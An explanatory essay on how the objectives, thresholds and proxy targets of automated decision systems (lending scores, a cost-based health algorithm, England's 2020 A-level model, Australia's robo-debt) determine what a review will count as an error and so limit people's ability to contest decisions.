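# How the objectives of automated decision systems affect people's ability to contest decisions

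## What these systems optimise and what it means to contest a decision

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people, or produce scores that employees and officials use to make those decisions. Banks use them to accept or refuse loan applications, employers to screen job applicants, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and governments to determine who qualifies for benefits. The operator is the company or public body that uses the system, and the affected person is the person the decision is about. Some systems apply rules written by people. Others use machine learning, in which a computer applies statistical methods to records of past cases to derive a rule.

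Anyone who builds a system with machine learning has to specify an objective, which is a quantity the computer tries to maximise or minimise, such as expected profit or the number of wrong predictions. An objective has to be measurable, but what the operator cares about often isn't. Police forces want to know where crime happens, for example, but many crimes go unobserved, so builders of crime-prediction systems often use arrests as a proxy, meaning a measurable substitute.

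A system's objective affects people's ability to dispute its decisions because it shapes what the operator will recognise as a mistake. A lender that aims to minimise its losses can easily concede that it had the wrong income on file. It has much less reason to concede anything to an applicant who says she would have repaid, since it already knew that some of the people it refused would have repaid.

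### From purpose to refusal

A decision's purpose is what it should achieve according to the law, the policy or the operator. For a lender, the purpose might be to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that nobody can observe repayment on the day of the application. The lender therefore has to infer it from things it can measure.

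The lender first defines "will repay" in terms of something its records contain. It might count a past loan as repaid if the borrower never fell more than three months behind, and as a default otherwise. This recorded outcome is the target. It already differs slightly from the lender's purpose, because a loan counts as a default even if the borrower fell four months behind and then repaid it in full with interest.

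The lender next needs features, which are recorded facts about each person, such as income, credit history and how much of their available credit they use. It then fits a model, a formula that turns features into a score. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a simple way to do this. The computer looks for the scoring rule r that minimises the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all past borrowers, where xᵢ is the features of borrower i, and yᵢ is 1 if that borrower repaid and 0 if not. With enough data, the best score under this objective is the share of past borrowers with the same features who repaid. If eight in ten repaid, the next applicant with those features gets 0.8.

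A lender turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold, the score at which refusal changes to approval. No threshold separates good borrowers from bad ones perfectly, because their scores overlap, as a diagram in Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* illustrates. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If lending to someone who defaults is as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, the threshold that minimises expected cost is one half. If defaults are worse, the threshold should be higher.

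A single refusal therefore depends on two objectives. The lender trains the model to minimise prediction error and sets the threshold to minimise cost or maximise profit. If the threshold is above one half, the lender will turn down some applicants who, by its own estimate, would probably repay.

Errors can occur at any stage of this process. The applicant may have given the wrong salary, the lender may have recorded it incorrectly, and the model's estimates are uncertain. But a decision can also turn out badly without any error. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a young borrower with a high salary and little debt who defaults because she loses her job. A lender that uses a threshold accepts in advance that some of its decisions will turn out like this. It also accepts that it will refuse some applicants who would have repaid, though it never finds out which ones because they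 don't receive a loan.

### Three kinds of automation

Not every automated decision involves a target and a score. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three things people call automation, and the objective enters each at a different point.

An operator can write existing rules into software. Many government agencies do this with eligibility for benefits, and a lender could do it with a rule such as "refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the past six years". The software itself optimises nothing. Any objective belongs to the policymakers who wrote the rule, and an affected person can check the decision against the written rule. This check is useful because programmers sometimes misread policies and fill gaps in vague ones with their own judgment. The weakness of such systems is that they accept only the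 information they have fields for. For example, the textbook describes a form for deciding who should get a state-provided carer. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee.

A second approach is to imitate human judgment. The textbook's example is essay-grading software, which developers train on teachers' past grades with the objective of matching them. A lender could likewise train a model on the decisions of its retired loan officers. Better writers tend to use more sophisticated vocabulary, so a grading model that rewards long words may match teachers' grades fairly well without checking whether the essay makes sense. A student with a poor grade can still ask a teacher to read the essay, since the teacher's judgment is the standard the model is meant to match.

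The loan decision described above is a third type, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimisation. The operator chooses a target, and the computer works out from data which features predict it and how much each should count. They compare this with traditional college admissions, where an admissions office weighs achievement, character, special circumstances and whatever else it thinks important. Under predictive optimisation, the college trains a model to predict applicants' grade point average and admits those with the highest predicted averages. Predictive accuracy determines the weights, so people who would once have argued about how much allowance to make for hardship now have to argue about the target.

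Critics benefit from the operator having to name a target, because the makers of traditional rules often leave their reasons unstated. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on housing assistance in the United States, where housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents. Helping those households looks closer to the policy's basic aim. The authorities may have had their reasons, but these are very hard to discover afterwards. The drawback of naming a target is that operators easily come to equate a good decision with an accurate prediction of that target. Greater accuracy would not address the complaint of someone who thinks, for example, that the decision should have taken account of need.

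In practice, the boundary between imitation and prediction is blurry. A fraud model trained on cases that investigators marked as fraudulent predicts what investigators would say, though it may appear to predict fraud. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think many attempts to predict a seemingly objective target are like this.

### Contesting, recourse and justification

Contesting a decision means claiming that it was wrong and demanding that somebody review, correct or revoke it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes this from recourse, which means the steps a person can take to get a better decision next time.

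A lender might tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income $5,000 higher. This is help with recourse, which assumes that the refusal was correct and leaves her to find a better-paid job and apply again. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio on file might be a clerical error or out of date, or the bank might have used the wrong formula. If Aisha doesn't have the debts, advice on paying them off is no use to her, and she needs to see the figure on file instead.

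An applicant who asks for recourse accepts that the lender's decision was sound, and both of them can benefit if she becomes a better customer. If she contests the decision instead, their interests diverge. Huang and Grote point out that an operator may prefer an error to stay hidden, because discovery could reduce trust in it or expose it to liability.

Justification concerns whether the operator should be using this model on anyone, which depends on its reliability, its fairness, and whether the target measures what it should. The developers and the operator bear the burden of proof, and experts do most of the checking, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself. Whether the model is justified also does not settle whether its decision about her is correct, since a model that does well across the whole population may still be wrong about her.

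Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. They require a person contesting a decision to provide only the weaker kind, which shows a serious possibility of error. They also assume, for simplicity, that no human took part in the original decision, which they admit is unrealistic in some fields.

Huang and Grote deliberately define contestability narrowly, in contrast to the much broader definition by Alfrink and colleagues, who see it as protection against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions. Alfrink and colleagues' account centres on human intervention and requires a procedure that connects affected people with those who control the system, who must be able to step in. Much of what Huang and Grote call justification would count as contestability under that definition. Huang and Grote prefer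 to keep the two apart because the information that would justify a model for a whole population may be very different from what one person needs to dispute one decision.

The choice of definition determines where complaints about the objective go. Huang and Grote discuss targets that drift away from what they should measure as a matter of justification. On their terms, an applicant who thinks her lender is predicting the wrong thing has a complaint about the system, and proving it would not by itself show that the lender should have approved her. On the broader definition, she is contesting the decision. The narrower definition seems easier to apply to a single refusal, but it leaves open where she should take her complaint about the system.

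### What a person can challenge

An applicant who objects to a refusal might be objecting to any of five things.

1. The recorded facts. The income on file is wrong, out of date or missing.
2. The model. The facts are right, but the score misjudges her, or misjudges people with her features.
3. The threshold. The score is reasonable, but the lender demands too much certainty and turns away too many people who would repay.
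4. The objective, including the target. The lender is predicting or maximising the wrong thing, for example its income from late fees.
5. The use of automation at all. Nobody should leave this kind of decision to software, however accurate it is.

The first two items, wrong facts and bad estimates, are errors by the lender's own standards, so a lender that takes those standards seriously has a reason to reverse the decision. The threshold and the objective are the standards themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can dispute these too. For example, a student might argue that schools shouldn't penalise the use of generative AI in exams, or that a cheating detector's threshold leads to too many false accusations. But they leave such arguments out of their framework because they expect the two sides to settle most disputes by negotiation, without a court, and in a negotiation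 it helps to hold the operator to principles it already accepts. This is a sensible reason for concentrating on facts and estimates, but it means the framework has least to offer when the operator's principles are the problem.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would put the fifth item first. They argue that the question of whether an organisation may legitimately use such a system comes before the question of how fairly the system treats different groups.

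In 2019 the Australian government consulted on eight proposed voluntary principles for AI, one of which was that people should be able to "challenge the use or output of the algorithm". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 of the 116 published responses that mentioned contesting, appeals or remedies. Some respondents treated contestability as a principle in its own right, others as a means to fairness or accountability. Respondents broadly saw it as protection for individuals against more powerful operators, and most pictured it as the kind of review that already exists for human decisions, through internal complaints, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts.

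Many respondents wanted to widen the grounds of challenge (the reasons a reviewer will accept for changing a decision) to include the features an algorithm uses, the data developers trained it on and the rules it follows. Some also doubted that individuals could mount such a challenge against a complex and opaque system. Only one respondent, Deakin University, considered that such challenges might require new institutions. Most responses came from academics and companies, so Lyons and colleagues warn against reading them as the views of the public, let alone of the people these systems affect most.

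In a 2021 article about the research for the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, the team asked on what grounds anyone can contest a decision if the algorithm followed the process its programmers gave it. A recent example was Australia's "robo-debt", an automated system that the government used for four years to match welfare payments against tax returns and send people notices of debt. The government was legally required to prove each debt, but the notices pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Some recipients won at a tribunal for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Many people who received notices had never contested them.

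## How the objective determines what counts as an error

People who received robo-debt notices had a law on their side. A refused loan applicant may have nothing comparable. If the lender's software did exactly what the lender built it to do, there is a short argument that some complaints will fail on review, however good they are:

1. A review changes a decision only if it finds an error.
2. An error is a departure from a standard.
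3. The review takes the system's objective as its standard.
4. Some sound objections concern things that the objective leaves out.
5. Therefore, those objections fail.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. The best one to reject is the premise that reviewers judge decisions by the system's objective. An operator can run its reviews that way, but the system doesn't require it to.

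### An applicant just below the threshold

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $4,000 when a borrower defaults. If an applicant's probability of repaying is p, the lender's expected profit from approving her is

1,000p − 4,000(1 − p) = 5,000p − 4,000.

This is above zero when p is above 0.80, so a lender that wants to maximise profit sets its threshold there. In general, the threshold is the loss on a default divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

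Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose score gives her a 0.76 probability of repaying. If the score is accurate, 76 of every 100 applicants like her would repay, earning the lender $76,000, and 24 would default, costing it $96,000. Lending to all 100 would therefore lose $20,000, or an average of $200 per applicant. If the lender's objective is to maximize profit, none of the 100 refusals counts as an error, even though 76 of those applicants would have repaid.

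The table shows what happens to her application if various things change.

| What changes | Her probability of repaying | Threshold | Expected gain from approving her | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.80 | −$200 | Refuse |
| She proves that she badly needs the money | 0.76 | 0.80 | −$200 | Refuse |
| She corrects the income on file | 0.84 | 0.80 | +$200 | Approve |
| The loss on a default is $3,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 | +$40 | Approve |
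| The lender values meeting a serious need at $300 | 0.76 | 0.74 | +$100 | Approve |

Correcting her income works because income affects p. Even if she proved beyond doubt that she needs the money, the calculation would come out the same, because the lender has in effect given need a value of zero.

The last two rows both change the objective, but only one involves a value judgement. How much a default costs is a question of fact. If the lender's accounts show that it recovers more from defaulters than it assumed, then the $4,000 figure was wrong, and the lender has a reason to reconsider everyone who scored between 0.75 and 0.80. But the applicant can't see those accounts.

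Somebody has to decide that meeting a serious need is worth $300, because the figure isn't in any accounts. Lending to 100 needy applicants at 0.76 would still lose $20,000 in cash. The lender would now accept that loss as the price of helping them, though a commercial lender will probably resist doing so.

### Correct by which standard?

The 76 good borrowers still seem to have a complaint, and Freiesleben and colleagues have definitions that make it precise. They distinguish three decisions about a person i:

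- The normatively correct decision is d*(i) = yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the person has the property that the operator cares about and 0 if not. For a lender, this means approving exactly the people who would repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(xᵢ) > τ and refuse otherwise. Here xᵢ is the person's true features, p(xᵢ) is the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the threshold.
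- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃ᵢ) > τ and refuse otherwise. The lender has only a model's estimate p̂ and the features x̃ᵢ in its records, and either may be wrong.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. "Normative" here refers to the principle the operator has committed itself to, whether or not that principle is morally justified.

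If 0.76 is the true probability, all 100 refusals are epistemically correct and 76 of them are normatively incorrect. The 76 therefore have a ground for complaint under these definitions, and Freiesleben and colleagues consider it stronger than an epistemic one. But none of the 76 can show that she is one of them, because none got a loan to repay. Each can only offer further evidence about herself and hope that it raises the estimate above 0.80. The applicant with the wrong income on file is better placed. Her true probability is 0.84, but the lender acted on 0.76, and a payslip might be enough to prove the mistake.

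Both kinds of contestability take the operator's norms as given. The property y is whatever the operator cares about, τ is the risk it has chosen to run, and Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about either. The definitions include neither need nor the $4,000. If the lender overestimated its losses and should have set the threshold at 0.75, it would presumably call refusing someone at 0.76 a mistake. The refusal would still count as epistemically correct, because the definition uses the threshold that the lender chose.

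Freiesleben and colleagues note that where past discrimination has shaped the data, even an epistemically correct decision is a doubtful standard, and they leave that problem to research on fairness. They also assume that the two sides want the same thing, because people likely to repay are trying to convince a lender that wants to lend to them. They accept that this assumption fails in many real disputes. It fails for the applicant at 0.76, who can agree with the lender on every fact about her, including that she would probably repay, and still disagree about the loan.

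### Where the argument is weakest

A lender can reverse a refusal without finding an error, for example to keep a long-standing customer happy or to avoid a newspaper story. But applicants can't demand such favours, so the premise that a review has to find an error is close enough to true for anyone who contests a decision.

It is also hard to call something an error without some standard, but that standard needn't be accuracy or profit. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* lists other properties that can make a decision good: the target suits the goal, the operator considers all the relevant factors and no irrelevant ones, the decision respects principles such as need or desert, and people can understand the policy and perhaps contest it. The chapter adds that people might regard even a fairly inaccurate process as good if it has some of these properties. A reviewer using this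 list could find fault with the lender's refusal without disputing any numbers.

The premise that some sound objections concern things outside the objective has plenty of support. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that choosing an objective involves value judgements from the start. Builders may leave out things that matter when they turn what they care about into a quantity. If they care about several things, they have to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of another, as the lender does if it prices need at $300. Some choices have little to do with values, as when builders choose a measure of error because it is easy to compute with.

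The list of options can also be too short. Laufer and colleagues point out that optimisation only compares the choices in the model, and the lender's model has two, approve and refuse. Suppose the applicant's brother offers to guarantee part of the loan, which would cut the lender's loss on a default to $3,000. Lending to her would then be profitable, but the model has no option that includes his guarantee.

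A system can account for values that its objective leaves out. Builders often include these values as constraints, which are conditions a decision has to meet however well it does on the objective. Laufer and colleagues give fairness as a common example. A lender could maximise profit on condition that a tenth of its loans go to people in serious need, so an applicant should check the constraints before complaining that the system ignores need.

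People who agree on the purpose can still reasonably disagree about the objective. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes research on giving subsidies to households so that a sudden loss of income doesn't push them into financial trouble. An agency could minimise the expected number of households that get into trouble, or it could minimise the risk to the worst-off household. Both objectives are defensible, and in some cases they prioritise households in exactly the opposite order.

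Suppose a subsidy would cut one household's risk of harm from 90% to 80% and another's from 50% to 10%, and the agency can afford only one subsidy. An agency that wants to minimise the expected number of households harmed would choose the second household, because the subsidy reduces its risk by four times as much, whereas an agency that wants to protect the worst-off would choose the first. In either case, the household that misses out can reasonably argue that it should have come first, but a reviewer who checks the decision against the agency's chosen objective will find no error.

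It seems fair for a commercial lender to dismiss the objection "I need the money," since a bank isn't a charity. A housing authority or a hospital has much less reason to dismiss such an objection, because its job is to meet needs.

The mathematics does not support the remaining premise, that the review takes the objective as its standard. The formula 5,000p − 4,000 shows which applicants are profitable, but not whether a reviewer should be asking about profit. Laufer and colleagues argue that optimising something does not by itself make a decision legitimate, because whoever specifies the objective can make it serve narrow interests. Their example is a social media advertiser that targets adverts to maximise engagement, which may not be best for society.

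An operator could instead tell its reviewers to ask whether a decision serves its purpose. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes this as one of the main benefits of human review. A person can consider facts that the software has no field for, and can notice when applying a rule mechanically defeats its purpose. In the case of the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems, a reviewer who checked only whether the software had scored the answers correctly would have let the result stand, but one who remembered that the form was meant to find out who needs a carer would have rejected it.

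For public bodies, the law may already require something like this. According to the chapter, government decisions often need a rational basis, and rules that don't help to achieve the government's stated policy goals conflict with due process. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose work the chapter draws on, point out that private companies have no corresponding obligation. This is partly because people can often get what they need only from the government, whereas a refused borrower can try another lender. That option helps little if the other lenders use the same data and similar thresholds.

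Applying the purpose helps the applicant only if the purpose includes what she cares about. A public loan scheme for people in hardship presumably exists to meet need, so a reviewer who applied its purpose could approve her. If a commercial lender's purpose is profit, applying it doesn't help her. The chapter warns against confusing objections to a target as a poor proxy for the operator's goal with objections to the goal itself.

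Consistency is also a good reason to tie reviewers to the objective. Suppose the hardship scheme uses the lender's threshold, and its reviewers approve needy applicants at 0.76 who appeal. Equally needy applicants at 0.76 who don't appeal get nothing. A purpose such as "help people in hardship" is also vague, and Abebe and colleagues warn that vague standards can leave important choices to people who are harder to supervise, and whose biases may then play a larger role.

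The best answer to both worries is probably to put a value on need in the objective, so that the threshold falls to 0.74 for everyone in need, whether or not they appeal. But somebody first has to notice that the objective leaves need out. Reviewers see the cases where this omission hurts people, but they have no reason to report it if they can't consider anything outside the objective.

### What critics gain from an explicit objective

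Defenders of automated decisions can accept most of this and still call the comparison unfair, because human decision makers also leave things out, and it is often impossible to tell what. A loan officer who refuses the applicant doesn't have to assign a weight to need, and may not know why she refused. The lender's formula at least shows that need has no weight.

According to a table in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, predictive optimisation forces the operator to name a target and lets people measure how accurate the predictions are, whereas traditional rules may fail to achieve what their makers wanted. But predictive optimisation makes it harder to include principles such as need. An operator can combine several goals into one target as a weighted sum, though according to the chapter this quickly becomes unwieldy and the result rarely gets much debate.

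American housing authorities give veterans priority on waiting lists for housing vouchers without stating the objective. Johnson and Zhang (2019), in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, call this a "transparency paradox" because anyone can see which categories an authority prioritises, but not why. A family that spends more than 30% of its income on rent but ranks below veterans can check whether the authority applied its list correctly. It would struggle to show that the list is failing, because the authority hasn't explained what the list is for.

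If the authority used an algorithm instead, it would have to choose an outcome to predict, such as homelessness, and help the people at highest risk. The family could then ask whether veterans are at higher risk, or whether homelessness is the right outcome to predict. Johnson and Zhang think this might also help stigmatized groups, such as people with substance dependence who are likely to become homeless.

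Their later paper, *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), argues that critics often compare algorithms with the wrong alternative. Agencies that distribute help mostly don't leave the choice to individual caseworkers. Policymakers decide which attributes matter, group measures such as income into categories, and write rules that give each category a priority. Johnson and Zhang ask how power influences these choices. In an article by Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, Johnson notes that points systems for vouchers often rank homelessness below age and disability, and suggests that advocates for elderly or disabled people may have more political power.

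Manual categories also have an advantage, which Johnson calls "value pluralism". An authority might put veterans first out of gratitude for their service, and also give points for disability because disabled people find it harder to rent. Someone who chose the risk of homelessness as the only outcome would leave out both reasons. So the low priority of families with heavy rents might reflect a value that the authorities hold but never wrote down. Johnson and Zhang's data describe only the manual rules, and they cautiously predict the benefits of replacing those rules with an algorithm.

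Abebe and colleagues make a more general case for writing goals down. An employer that wants the "most qualified applicant" can mean almost anything by it, but someone who builds a model to rank applicants has to decide what good performance is and how to measure it. This gives people outside the organisation something specific to argue about. Abebe and colleagues add that calls for transparency and participation are about how an organisation makes its rules, and leave open what the rules should be. Having to specify an objective pushes people towards discussing what the rules should be. Most people can discuss the choice of objective without understanding the inside of a complicated model.

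Formalisation serves some values badly. Abebe and colleagues accept that some values are hard to quantify, that builders tend to use whatever data is available, and that technical problems can distract everyone from the original goal. People who care mainly about a value that formalisation serves badly may reasonably object to involving a computer at all.

The most detailed argument for explicit objectives is in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), which argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, given the right regulation. Managers can lie about why they preferred one candidate, and often they don't know their own reasons. The paper distinguishes the screener, the rule that scores candidates, from the trainer, the program that uses past data to find the rule that does best on a given objective. With the right records, an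 investigator can find out exactly what the trainer optimised and which data it had. She can also rerun the screener with one fact about the candidate changed, which nobody can do with a manager.

Knowing a system's objective can help an investigator trace a gap between groups to its cause. Suppose a company uses a model to hire for data entry and hires fewer women than men. The company may have trained the model to predict hours at work instead of the amount of data entered, which could disadvantage women who have more to do at home. It may have collected more useful information about men than about women. It may have trained the model badly, perhaps on purpose, and an auditor could detect the poor training by training a better model with the same data and objective. Or the gap may come from disadvantages that women face outside the company. These explanations would be much harder to tell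 apart if a human recruiter had made the decisions.

Comparable access would help the refused loan applicant a lot. She could ask where the $4,000 came from and show that the lender gives no weight to need. But discrimination is an unusually favourable case for contesting a decision, because the court applies the law rather than the employer's objective. Someone who shows that the employer's choice of outcome disadvantages women can challenge that choice under a legal standard. The loan applicant may have only an accurate description of how her lender works. Kleinberg and colleagues say that an explicit objective lets people ask whether the employer chose a reasonable outcome to predict, but they treat whether the answer matters legally as a separate question.

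### Disclosure and the power to change the objective

An objective can be explicit to the people who built the system but hidden from everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want operators to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They think that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Abebe and colleagues likewise point out that although someone has to choose an objective, they don't have to do so openly or consult the people it will affect.

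An article in Tech Policy Press describes how design choices in an American government agency's software can determine the outcome of many cases without the public notice and comment that administrative law requires. These choices also influence what goes into the record that courts use to review the agency's decisions, so a poor design could make itself harder to challenge.

Disclosure isn't enough either. Suppose the lender publishes its formula but allows its reviewers to correct only the data. The applicant now knows for certain that the formula gives no weight to need, but her complaint still fails because the reviewers can't change the objective. She has to reach someone with the authority to do so, such as the lender's board, a regulator or a legislature.

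Critics of pretrial risk assessment had more success with an argument of this kind. Some American courts use statistical tools to help decide whether to release people awaiting trial. Abebe and colleagues explain that these tools may predict whether someone will miss a court appointment, while the legal question is whether they will flee or hurt somebody. Many people miss appointments because they have no transport or got the time wrong. Because the tools have an explicit target, critics could point out how it differs from the legal question. More than a hundred civil rights organisations opposed the tools in their existing form or raised serious concerns about them. Abebe and colleagues report that the difficulty of modelling risk properly was leading people to change the models and to reconsider whether courts should use them.

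A defendant acting alone would have found it much harder to get that far, and winning such an argument may not help the person who first made it. If the lender decides next year to value need at $300, the threshold for people in need falls to 0.74 from then on. This year's applicant at 0.76 still has no loan unless the lender also agrees to reopen old cases.

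## Proxy objectives and decisions that serve the wrong purpose

A commercial lender that predicts repayment is predicting something it cares about. Hospitals and exam regulators often have no record of what they care about, so they have to predict something else. This makes some bad decisions very hard to contest, because a reviewer who checks the prediction may find that it was correct even though the decision defeats the system's purpose.

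### Why operators settle for proxies

No single number sums up a patient's health, but an American hospital that wants to find the patients with the greatest need for care does have an exact record of what each patient cost last year, because it needed one for billing. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that predicting costs follows naturally from why hospitals collect data, though machine learning researchers might see it as a naive mistake.

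Other operators have several purposes at once. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that a college that ranked applicants by predicted grades would favour people who take easy classes. The ranking also wouldn't account for the college's wish for students with varied interests. Sometimes the outcome a system is meant to predict never happens. England cancelled its school exams in 2020, so nobody could look up how pupils would have done in them.

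Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes three ways a proxy can simplify a purpose. It can leave out some of the things that matter, include them all but weight them wrongly, or measure something else that tends to go along with the purpose. Healthcare cost, used as a proxy for illness, is an example of the third. Sick people's care usually costs more than healthy people's, so cost is a decent guide to illness on average, but it fails for sick people whose care costs little.

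### A correct prediction and a wrong decision

Suppose a hospital runs a programme that gives extra nursing support to patients with serious long-term illnesses. It predicts each patient's healthcare costs for the coming year and admits everyone above $7,000. Two patients have the same illnesses, equally severe. The first has expected costs of $8,000. The second's are $5,000 because she sees specialists less often, as the nearest is two hours away and each visit loses her a day's pay. The programme admits only the first patient.

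If the year goes as predicted and the bills come to $8,000 and $5,000, an auditor who compares predictions with outcomes will find no error. If the second patient asks for a review, the reviewer will find that her diagnoses and the cost estimate were correct, and that the hospital applied the same threshold to everyone. But the programme is for people who are very ill, and she is as ill as the patient who got in. Her lower costs may even mean that she isn't getting the care she needs.

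If her file were missing a diagnosis, she could have it corrected, but this would help only to the extent that people with that diagnosis cost more. A more accurate model could make things worse for patients like her. Adding travel time as a feature would probably improve the hospital's cost predictions, because people who live far from a clinic use it less, but their scores would fall and some of them would lose their places. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of features affects which patients a model identifies, using a real programme of this kind.

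### A health algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, made that programme well known. They obtained the scores that a commercial algorithm gave to patients at a large academic hospital in the United States. Health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. The study covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race.

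The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs, and it did not use race as a feature. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for a programme of extra care. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The score did not measure need, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. But their care cost about as much as that of White patients with the same score. In the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

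Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underrate how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get to appointments or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite research on discrimination and mistrust of doctors.

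To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so the 46.5% figure is a measure of the disparity and not a prediction of what a better algorithm would achieve.

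A second experiment comes closer to such a prediction. The researchers trained three new models the same way but gave each a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
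| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding expensive patients and at finding ill ones. The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, but a hospital that looked only at these overall results might not have thought the choice very important.

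The doctors who made many of the enrolment decisions corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores.

After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working to put such improvements into use.

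In 2020, Congress asked a federal agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in healthcare, and the agency invited evidence from the public, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. But the use of cost predictions seems to have continued despite the criticism. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that tools using future costs as a proxy for health were still widely deployed.

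### Why no patient could have found the fault

If a Black patient just below the threshold had obtained her entire file, including her claims, predicted costs and score, she could have checked every entry and found nothing wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues' test of rerunning the model with one fact changed would not have helped her either, because race wasn't a feature.

She might have met a White patient with the same score and fewer illnesses, but that would have proved little, because people with similar health have different costs for many reasons. The pattern appears only in averages over thousands of patients. Finding it requires their scores, costs and medical records, and knowledge of what the algorithm predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues say such access is rare because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. Even the hospital could have missed the problem if it had checked the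 predictions only against costs.

Even if the patient had proved the pattern, that wouldn't have shown that she should have had a place. Under a different target, some Black patients below the threshold would have got places and others wouldn't, and she couldn't have known which group she was in until somebody rescored everyone. Places were also limited, so if rescoring had given some patients places, others would have lost theirs. The study strongly supports changing the target, but it isn't enough for any particular patient to win a case.

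### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the main school-leaving exams in England, and universities use the grades to choose students. The government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes how grades were awarded instead. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Exam boards then adjusted the grades with a statistical model.

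Ofqual's first aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. But the education secretary had also directed it to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. The teachers' grades were much too high for that. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at B or above from 51.1% in 2019 to 65%, and the share at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%.

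The model therefore predicted how many pupils at each school would get each grade. The predicted share of pupils at a school who get a given grade or better is

P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in recent years. The term q is the share expected among this year's pupils, and p is the share expected among past pupils, given their results in exams at 16 and how those results relate to A-level grades nationally. If this year's pupils did better at 16 than their predecessors, q is larger than p and the prediction goes up. The last term, r, reduces this adjustment if the exam board can't trace some pupils' earlier results.

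The interim report gives the example of a school with 35 pupils in a subject. From 2017 to 2019, 95.5% of the school's pupils got at least an E, the lowest passing grade. This year's pupils did slightly better at 16, so the predicted share rises to 95.5 + 0.89 × (97.5 − 95.9), or 96.9%. That leaves 3.1% of the 35 pupils, or about one, to fail. The exam board then assigns provisional grades by going down the teachers' ranking. The top three pupils get an A*, the next five get an A, and so on down to the 35th, who fails.

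That pupil failed because her teachers ranked her last and some earlier pupils at the school had failed. Nobody had to judge her work to be a fail, and her teachers may have given her a passing grade. Good coursework couldn't change the school's predicted distribution of grades. At most, it could have persuaded her teachers to rank her higher, and then another pupil would have failed. She could have shown an error in her own case if the exam board had used the wrong school's results or mixed up two names, but if it applied the model correctly, her complaint was about the model itself.

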